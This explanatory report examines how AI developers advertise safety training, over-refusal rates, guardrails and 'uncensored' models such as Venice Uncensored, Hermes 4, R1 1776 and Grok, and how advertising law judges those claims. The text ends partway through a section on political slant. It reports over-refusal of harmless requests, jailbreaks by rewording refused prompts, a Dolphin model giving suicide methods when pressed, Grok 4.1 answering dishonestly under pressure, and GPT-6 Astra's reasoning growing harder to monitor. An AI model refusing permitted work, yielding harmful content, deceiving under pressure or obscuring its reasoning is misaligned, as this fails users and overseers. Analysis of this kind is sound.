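# How AI companies use arguments for and against safety training to sell their products

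## What safety training is and how the law judges a sales claim about it

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety training, one of the later stages of building them, teaches a model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules of conduct. Between 2024 and 2026, companies used arguments both for and against this training to sell their products. Some advertised models without it, arguing that it amounts to censorship. Security companies advertised protection against its failures. The developers that spend the most on it presented the resulting safety as a reason to buy their models. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of how the training works and of advertising law.

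### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This doesn't teach it to treat a chemistry lesson differently from instructions for a weapon, so safety training has to add that distinction afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. For each category of risky request, such as erotic content, private data or help with wrongdoing, staff write a specification of which answers are acceptable. They attach it to sample requests and have a model reason about the rules before answering. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the specification from the requests and train a new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning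 that follows, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's older scheme, the score depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

Safety training produces a boundary between requests the model answers and requests it declines, and the boundary depends heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained in the older way, two requests for the same electrical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

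Both of the familiar faults of safety training follow from this. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, often by making a harmful request look harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives examples of over-refusal. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, would not help with a website about freedom of speech because it would feature "debatable content". When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, the same model responded with a warning about discrimination.

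Hasan and Biswas measured both faults in 21 models that anyone can download. Five of the models had the following results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3 | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
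| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A high refusal rate, meaning the share of a given set of prompts that a model declines to answer, is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Most of these models are small, and some are several generations old. The harm figures in the right-hand column are also less reliable than the over-refusal figures in the left, because the two AI judges' grades matched closely on over-refusal but much less on harm.

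The trade-off between safety and helpfulness does occur within a single product line. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on coding requests related to hacking, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI responded to the trade-off by changing what it rewards in training. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced the refuse-or-comply score with a product, r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but scores low, so the model does best by giving as much help as the rules allow. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the new method produced safer answers than the old one when the request could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe answers when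 the user was plainly malicious. OpenAI graded the answers itself, using one of its own models.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a separate filter, usually a smaller AI system, that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Security companies sell guardrails for other companies' models, and the large developers build their own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the filters around Claude Fable 5, a model whose underlying system is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic set the filters to trigger even on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, but to users it looks as if the model is refusing reasonable questions.

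Fable 5 rarely over-refuses, meaning that it rarely turns down harmless requests. Its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, records "very low rates" of over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. The model's filters intervened more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the system passed about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model, and another tester, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. Two months after launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology filter and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. So a customer who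 complains of a censored model may be complaining about a filter, which the seller can loosen without retraining the model.

### Three sales arguments

The censorship argument is that refusals let the developer control what users may read and write. Eric Hartford's Dolphin, a family of freely downloadable models, came with the statement "Dolphin is uncensored" and the explanation that its training data had been filtered to remove "alignment and bias". Over-refusal is the best evidence for this argument. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one of Hasan and Biswas's tests. But their figures for Qwen show that a developer can remove nearly all over-refusal and keep the refusals that matter, which weakens the case for removing safety training altogether.

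The brittleness argument holds that safety training breaks too easily for anyone to rely on it. Yuan and colleagues write that "In practice, the refusal paradigm is brittle". OpenAI was introducing a replacement at the time, so this criticism of the old product helped promote the new one. Security companies instead conclude from the same weakness that customers should buy a guardrail. There is good evidence for the weakness. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes more than 3,200 trials in which researchers took prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused and reworded them without changing their meaning. The models refused over 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got through, though both models are now old. The argument also applies to guardrails, since Anthropic acknowledges that users can jailbreak its filters.

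Some companies sell safety as a feature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users". The safeguards are part of the pitch because Anthropic could not offer the model to the public without them. Anthropic also sells freer access to the same underlying model, under the name Mythos, to organisations that pass its vetting for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

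### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it and still applies the definition of deception in its policy statement (FTC, 1983). Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, but the agency does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. It judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a group such as children or doctors, an ordinary member of that group. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

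Under the statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally treats safety claims the same way, so a seller can hardly argue that such a claim didn't matter to buyers. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and accurate text further down may not cure a false headline. Likewise, caveats in a long system card may not cure a misleading launch slogan. If reasonable people could understand a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

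Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that the FTC applies the same standards whether a company markets AI to businesses or to consumers, and that many of its recent cases over exaggerated AI claims involved marketing to businesses. This matters for guardrails because their buyers are mostly businesses.

### Evidence before the claim

A seller must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. This evidence is called substantiation, and the duty to hold it goes back to a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts the FTC's reasoning that a consumer should not have to enter "an economic gamble" on whether a product will perform as promised, so the seller needs a "reasonable basis" for the claim. The law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* points out that a claim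 without one is unlawful even if the product turns out to work.

How much evidence is enough? The FTC (1984) weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A claim that a chatbot is safe for children would need far more evidence than a claim that it writes politely, because the consequences of error are much worse. Cost is a weak excuse for most AI companies to lack evidence, since running a few thousand test prompts costs little compared with a clinical trial. Expert opinion is harder to apply, because a regulator cannot easily hold a company to a professional standard that the profession has not settled. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of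 a jailbreak.

The wording of an advertisement can also raise the standard of evidence. If it says that "tests prove" something, the seller must have tests that prove it. The seller must have its evidence when the advertisement runs, and can't wait for a complaint before testing. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be, but that evidence does not replace what the seller lacked when the advertisement ran. This timing rule is harder to meet for AI products than for most, because models change every few months and a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Regulators have already applied these rules to AI companies in a handful of settled cases.

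The FTC generally does not act against puffery, which is praise too vague to test or so exaggerated that ordinary customers do not take it seriously. This exemption has limits. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery and lost, because it appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

European law works much the same way. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans statements and omissions that mislead the average consumer and are likely to change a purchasing decision. It lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims and allows exaggeration that no one would take literally. A separate directive of 2006 covers misleading advertising to businesses. In the United Kingdom, the consumer rules are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, under which the Competition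 and Markets Authority can itself fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The British advertising industry's code is closest to the American reasonable-basis rule, because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before an advertisement appears.

### Three claims, sorted

Of the common slogans, "our safest model yet" is the closest to puffery, because on its own it doesn't specify a test or a kind of harm. OpenAI made a similar claim when it called the safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models "our most robust yet". But the slogan does compare the model with the company's earlier ones, so a regulator could reasonably read it as a statement of fact, especially if it appears beside a chart. The seller would then need results for the old and new models on the same tests under the same conditions, covering both unsafe answers and over-refusal, and would need to address any measure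 that got worse. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports better resistance to jailbreaks and about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Whether Astra is the company's safest model depends on which of these results a buyer cares about.

"Blocks 99% of attacks" is a factual claim, so the seller needs test results to support it before the advertisement runs. It means an attack success rate of 1%, which is the share of adversarial test prompts that obtain the forbidden output. A tester who sees no failures in 300 independent attempts can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, but with only 50 attempts the upper bound is about 6%. Choosing the attacks is harder than choosing the sample size, because the figure holds only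 for attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic's claim of "over 99%" for Fable 5 is suitably narrow because it refers to one specific technique, which Amazon researchers had reported. An advertisement that left out the technique would be making a much larger claim on the same evidence.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but a buyer should still ask whether the 99% is the share of single prompts blocked or the share of determined attackers stopped. The seller should also give the rate of false alarms, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking all prompts, including harmless ones.

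"No censorship" is ambiguous, which is especially risky for a seller given the rule about multiple meanings. A reasonable customer might take it to mean that the company added no refusal training of its own, that the model never refuses, that the service has no filter, or that the answers have no political slant. Each reading needs different evidence. For the claim about training, the seller needs records of what it did to the model and what it inherited from another developer's version. For the claim that the model never refuses, it needs refusal rates over a wide range of subjects, and even the very permissive DeepSeek-R1-7B refused some harmless prompts. For the claim about filters, it needs to disclose whatever the service still blocks, and for the claim about slant, it needs a test of political balance. The reading about slant has carried more official weight since July 2026, when the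 FTC proposed to treat undisclosed steering of a model's outputs as deception, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The simplest remedy is for the seller to say which meaning it intends.

### Safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a product or result as safer, or more relevant to safety, than the evidence shows. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a small butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron reportedly maintained at little cost and advertised at great expense. Scholl did not invent the word, according to a reader who replied to the post that it had been common among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

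The comparison is useful because greenwashing need not involve a lie. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save some water, as Scholl allowed, and they also save the hotel money. An AI company can also advertise a real safety team or test result that has little to do with the danger its customers worry about. But the comparison is imperfect because an outsider can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers still disagree about what would make an AI system safe. An accusation of safetywashing is therefore sometimes a disagreement about which risks deserve attention.

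Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of the charge in *Safetywashing*. They scored several dozen models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so on this evidence MT-Bench behaves like another capability test. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety. The advertised figure would be accurate, but the FTC would still have to consider what impression it left.

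## Venice, Nous Research and Perplexity: selling models as uncensored

Companies that sell uncensored models usually advertise a low refusal rate. This rate is easy to measure. The company writes a list of prompts, runs its own and its rivals' models on them, and counts how often each one refuses. But the result depends heavily on which prompts it chooses. In 2025 three companies sold models this way, with very different amounts of evidence. Venice, a chatbot service, launched a model with three percentages but didn't describe the test behind them. Nous Research, which develops downloadable models, described its test and released the answers. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made the narrower claim that it had removed Chinese state censorship from a model, and outsiders checked the claim.

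### Venice's 2.2%

Erik Voorhees, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched Venice in 2024 as a private chatbot that would not judge its users. *Welcome to Venice AI!* (Çıtak, 2024) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying, "It's not Venice's job to parent the children of the world". At the time, only subscribers, who paid $8 a month, could switch off the chatbot's "Safe Venice" mode.

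In July 2025 Venice released Venice Uncensored, which it had developed from a model by the French company Mistral, working with the team behind Dolphin. The model's sales page on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many companies' models, advertises the removal of "default safety and alignment layers" (OpenRouter, *Venice*, 2025). The launch announcement, *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), gave the model a "censorship refusal rate" of 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. By August, according to Bankless, Venice Uncensored was Venice's default text model, a subscription cost $18 a month, and the company was promising "honest answers to any question".

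OpenRouter didn't disclose who chose the prompts, how many there were, who judged the answers or which of Anthropic's Claude models was tested. A plausible guess is that there were 45 prompts, since one refusal in 45 is 2.2%, 32 in 45 is 71% and 29 in 45 is 64%. Forty-five is the smallest number of prompts that yields all three percentages, and the next is 89.

If the 2.2% refusal rate is right, it rests on a single refusal in 45 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1% to 12% for Venice, compared with about 56% to 84% for Claude and 49% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Chance can't explain the gap between Venice and the other two, but the test is too small to show which of those two refuses more. These intervals also assume that the prompts were a random sample of what customers ask, and a seller's own list almost never is. Even so, some resellers claim more than the 2.2% figure supports.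 Featherless, which hosts the model, describes it on its page *AskVenice/venice-uncensored* as engineered to decline no requests on moral grounds.

The rivals' scores also depend on the tester's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. *MinorBench* (2025) tested several models on 299 requests unsuitable for children, using four system prompts. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them under one prompt and 97.0% under another. Without knowing Venice's system prompt, nobody can tell whether the 64% score reflects the model or its instructions.

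### What a refusal rate mixes together

The larger problem is that a refusal rate adds justified refusals to unjustified ones. If a share q of the prompts is harmful, then:

refusal rate = q × (rate on harmful prompts) + (1 − q) × (rate on harmless prompts)

Most customers would consider a model good if it refused 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is 70% harmful, that model refuses 68% of the prompts (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%), which looks like heavy censorship. On a set that is 10% harmful, the same model refuses 14% (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5%).

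A reader also can't work out from the total how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones. The 71% reported for Claude could come from a model that refused 95% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones, if 70% of the prompts were harmful. It could also come from a model that refused 71% of the prompts on an entirely harmless set, and that model would be close to useless.

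This happens with real models too. *BioFirewall* (2026) had several models screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 47% and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 44.5%, which makes them look alike. But Sonnet refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, while Opus refused 71 and 18. Opus was much better at telling them apart. (Whether it should have refused any is debatable, since the job was to screen for dangerous sequences.)

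### Nous Research's RefusalBench

Nous Research published far more than Venice when it released Hermes 4 in August 2025. The company calls these models "neutrally-aligned". In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe their own test, RefusalBench. They wrote 166 prompts by hand, covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to classify which answers were refusals. The scores below are averages of five runs, and a higher score generally means fewer refusals.

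| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Nous picked the categories of request in its test because leading models refuse them, so those models were bound to score badly. The test is decent evidence that Hermes 4 answers more of these requests than its rivals do, but it doesn't measure how often the rivals refuse ordinary customers.

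Nous accepted that some refusals are right, so a refusal raises the score in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. This makes the test more sensible than a plain refusal rate but harder to interpret. If the categories are equal in size and the score is a simple average, a model that refused everything would score about 9, and one that answered everything would score about 91. Readers can't tell from the combined score how often Hermes 4 refused the requests that Nous thought it should refuse.

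Hermes 4's 5.8-point lead over Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also uncertain, because a score near 57 on 166 prompts has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. Repeating the same prompts five times reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't make the prompts more representative. Hermes 4's score also depends on whether it uses reasoning, the step in which the model works through a problem before answering. Turning reasoning off lowers the largest version's score by 14 points and the smallest version's from 74.3 to 39.9. An advertisement that quoted only the reasoning score would mislead a customer who planned to run the model without reasoning.

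Results for GPT-4o mini allow a rough comparison between tests. Its RefusalBench score implies that it refused at least about three-quarters of the prompts. Venice reported a refusal rate of 64% at launch, and *MinorBench* reported rates from 4% to 97%.

Teknium and colleagues thank an independent tester for verifying Hermes 4's results on three tests of writing and emotional intelligence, but not on RefusalBench. They released the models' answers from their evaluations, so a sceptic could regrade them, whereas Venice's customers had nothing comparable.

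### Perplexity's R1 1776

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. R1 also avoided or distorted subjects that the Chinese government censors. The evidence of this censorship is strong and doesn't come only from competitors. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1 and tested them on DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3. V3 censored 1,344 of its answers, about 13%, a much lower rate than R1's.

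Only 48 of those 1,344 answers were outright refusals. Censorship often takes the form of an answer, which would count as a success in a refusal rate. In an example from Microsoft, R1 responded to a request for the pros and cons of population control by praising the Chinese government's population policies and giving no cons.

Perplexity had a commercial reason to remove R1's censorship. The company wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. In February 2025 Perplexity released a retrained version as a free download and called it R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

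Perplexity presents its evidence on the model's download page, *R1 1776*. The company assembled more than 1,000 test questions in several languages, and human annotators and AI judges looked for answers that were evasive or "overly sanitized". This is a better measure than counting refusals because it can catch the kind of answer R1 gave about population control, but Perplexity chose the questions itself. It also claimed that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". That claim goes much further than saying one government's censorship has been removed, and a test for evasive or sanitized answers can't establish it.

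Microsoft provided one outside check on Perplexity's R1 1776 in April 2025, when it released its own retrained R1. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the original R1, Perplexity's version and Microsoft's on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that R1 had blocked. Perplexity's model answered 99.1%, Microsoft's 99.3% and the original about 45%. Microsoft had no interest in flattering a competitor, so this result is good support for Perplexity's claim.

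Microsoft also reported that its model's answers scored 1.3 times as high for satisfaction, and that the model produced harmful content less than half as often on a set of 320 requests. Microsoft ran these tests itself and used an internal AI system to grade satisfaction. But it had included 110,000 safety examples in its retraining, so a difference in harmful output is unsurprising. The difference suggests that a developer can remove political censorship from a model and still have it refuse dangerous requests.

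*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem with a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The academic researchers had the model suggest sensitive topics instead of using a fixed list of questions. They tested each topic with six requests and used the topics it refused to find more. They ran this search on the model at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each number in 8 bits to save computing costs. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, and the full-precision model refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model apologised and said it could not answer, while the full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown.

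One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full-precision model during development but served the compressed one to its paying API customers. People who paid for an uncensored model therefore got a partly censored one. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Nothing suggests that it knew earlier, but its evidence came from a different version of the model than the one it sold. Any seller that compresses a model, updates it or adds filters after testing could make the same mistake.

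| | Venice Uncensored | Hermes 4 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the prompts | Not disclosed | Nous Research | Perplexity |
| Number of prompts | Not disclosed; 45 would fit | 166 | More than 1,000 |
| Who judged the answers | Not disclosed | Claude Sonnet 4 | People and AI systems |
| Outside check | None known | None known, but answers released | Microsoft; Rager and colleagues |

### The case for fewer refusals

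The oldest argument for uncensored models is that people should control their own tools. Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, wrote in 2023, "It's my computer, it should do what I want". In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, he said he didn't oppose rules of conduct for models, but thought whoever runs the service should set them, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have a model that suits them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found this persuasive enough to pay Dolphin's computing costs.

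Dolphin's makers also have a more practical pitch for businesses. In their description of the Venice model, included in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, they complain that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini change system prompts and model versions as they please, which often breaks customers' software. The complaint is fair, but it supports downloading a model rather than removing its safety training, since a downloaded copy of an ordinary Llama model won't change unexpectedly either.

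Some buyers want models that don't refuse. People who defend computer systems, for example, need to discuss attacks, and an ordinary model may refuse to help them as if they were attackers. On Dailydave, a mailing list for security specialists, Robert Lee wrote in July 2024 that many people, himself included, "would be willing to pay extra for an uncensored version of chatgpt". Ross (2024), in *Re: LLMs and refusals*, replied that uncensored versions of the latest open models were almost certainly coming soon.

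Fiction is another common reason to want an uncensored model. When Teknium and colleagues gave several models clearly fictional scenes, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently interrupted with reminders that they were AI systems, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. They gave examples rather than counts, so this is weaker evidence than their benchmark, but the problem would be familiar to many novelists.

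The best recent evidence of over-refusal comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content moderation decisions. Researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against such criticism. The other five, including Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the repressive places and 14% of requests about the freer ones, even though the researchers sent every request from Australia.

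Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the widest gaps, at 16% and 59%. Some models refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping, claiming a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote one about Donald Trump. Someone who wants to protest against an authoritarian government has good reason to call this censorship.

The study is also much better than the tests that sellers publish. It covered 13,524 answers. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. AI classifiers sorted the answers, and people who checked a separate sample agreed with them 97% of the time. The requests about free and repressive countries were otherwise identical, so the difference between the two rates is meaningful even if readers disagree about what a model should write.

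But the study also weakens the case for buying an uncensored model, because a customer who only wants political criticism can get it from a mainstream product. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or poems.

### What the critics say

Critics of uncensored models object that judging models by how rarely they refuse rewards the loss of good refusals. In 2023, the 404 Media reporter asked one of Hartford's early Dolphin models how to commit suicide. It first gave a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined to answer, so a test that rewards low refusal rates would score Dolphin higher on this request.

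Both sides can be right, because they have different requests in mind. A refusal deprives someone of help with a flyer against the King of Thailand, but it may keep someone in a suicidal crisis much safer. To be useful to a buyer, a test has to separate harmless prompts from dangerous ones before counting refusals. *OR-Bench* (2024) scored a set of toxic prompts separately from its harmless ones, so Hasan and Biswas could report two error rates for each model. Venice could have published one refusal rate for lawful, harmless requests and another for dangerous ones.

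People can disagree about how to label prompts. The Oversight Board's researchers also asked models for theoretical justifications of violence against an authority and for satirical poems that depicted or endorsed such violence. The models refused more than 90% of these requests, wherever the target was. A political philosopher might call many of those refusals absurd, while a police force might welcome them. But a seller that published its prompts and its labels for them would at least let buyers see what they were disagreeing about.

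American advertising law can hold a seller to every reasonable meaning of "uncensored". Of the three companies' claims, Perplexity's was the safest in this respect because the company specified whose censorship it meant. That also made the claim the easiest to test and to prove false when the product fell short.

### The large developers make the claim too

Developers that invest heavily in safety training also advertise fewer refusals. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 that August partly by promising fewer unnecessary refusals. Reducing them was one aim of the new training method that Yuan and colleagues described. Microsoft put the retrained R1's 99.3% response rate at the top of its announcement.

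Unlike Venice's claims, these are usually promises of fewer *unnecessary* refusals, so they cover only harmless requests. Such a promise is more useful to a buyer, but it takes more evidence to support because someone has to decide which refusals were unnecessary.

The Oversight Board's figures show that such claims can be true for one kind of request and false for another. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for criticism of the freer governments, which fits Meta's advertising, but it refused 30% of those about repressive ones. GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests for lawful political criticism in each (23% and 24%).

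In 2026 the claims moved from models to their filters, as when Anthropic announced that its new biology filter for Fable 5 diverted far fewer requests. That claim covers one filter on one subject, and other testers still ran into blocks. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden inside stories, tested a range of models with 600 attempts each. Anthropic's filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 attempts and the newer Fable 5.1 on 585, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no blocks. Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the 14 puzzles that reached it, so the model could do the work that its filter was preventing. A refusal rate that doesn't separate the two would wrongly attribute the filter's blocks to the model.

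Developers can also choose an easy test. XSTest, an early set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports running the classic tests of this kind on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and finding the tests "close to saturated", meaning that the models now refuse hardly any of the prompts. A company could accurately advertise a very low refusal rate based on such a test, but its customers could still meet many needless refusals on other subjects, such as political criticism.

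## xAI's Grok: selling a model as truthful where rivals are "woke"

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, argues that other developers train their models to be politically correct at the expense of the truth, and that xAI's chatbot, Grok, puts the truth first. This pitch is much broader than Perplexity's promise to remove one government's censorship from one model. It combines claims about accuracy, political slant and refusals. There is good evidence that Grok refuses less than most models, but the evidence that it is more accurate or more neutral is weak.

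### The pitch

In April 2023, seven months before xAI launched Grok, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that he would build an alternative called TruthGPT. xAI launched Grok that November, promising it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, RNZ (2025) quoted Musk as promising a "maximally truth-seeking AI", even when the truth is "at odds with what is politically correct". Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) also noted that xAI wanted a chatbot that didn't need to be politically correct. The Columbia Journalism Review identified another selling point, Grok's direct connection to Musk's social network X, which lets it draw on what users are posting.

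SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made the same pitch to investors that year. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned sale of shares to the public, describes truth seeking as a "relentless pursuit" of objective facts and states the company's belief that Grok can deliver "the most objective and relevant insights". xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and Musk then announced a further change to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

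Nobody can test whether a pursuit is relentless, but "most objective" compares Grok with its competitors, so SpaceX needs results for both. "We believe" softens the claim, but a reader would still expect some comparison to support it. SpaceX's main argument is that access to X gives Grok current knowledge and "diverse viewpoints". Posts on X are current, but many are wrong, and a model that relies on them can repeat their errors. SpaceX also cites Grok's quick rise on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. That is a fair measure of scientific reasoning, but a model can be excellent at chemistry and still give slanted answers about immigration.

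Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX warns that AI output may "reflect unwanted forms of bias", mislead people or contain errors that are hard to detect. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in these documents, so the warning doesn't necessarily mean SpaceX has found these faults in its product. But SpaceX describes the product much more cautiously here than in its pitch.

### Refusals and accuracy

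Grok did well on refusals in both the Nous test and the Oversight Board's study. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash did just as well in the Oversight Board's study, and Musk had attacked earlier versions of Gemini as woke.

Grok has done less well on accuracy. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, the worst result of the eight, while Perplexity got 37% wrong. The test covers one narrow skill, and Grok 3 is long out of date. Still, a truth-seeking chatbot with live access to the web ought to be good at tracing a news report to its source.

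xAI's own results for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025, point in two directions. The company announced that the rate of invented facts in answers to information-seeking questions had fallen from about 12% to about 4%. Its model card, which is much like a system card, also gave results on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states to be true. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 gave dishonest answers 49% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4. So the newer version made fewer mistakes but gave way somewhat more often under pressure, and a buyer who wants the truth should care about both.

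### Political slant

In the largest study of political slant in AI models, *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 ordinary Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

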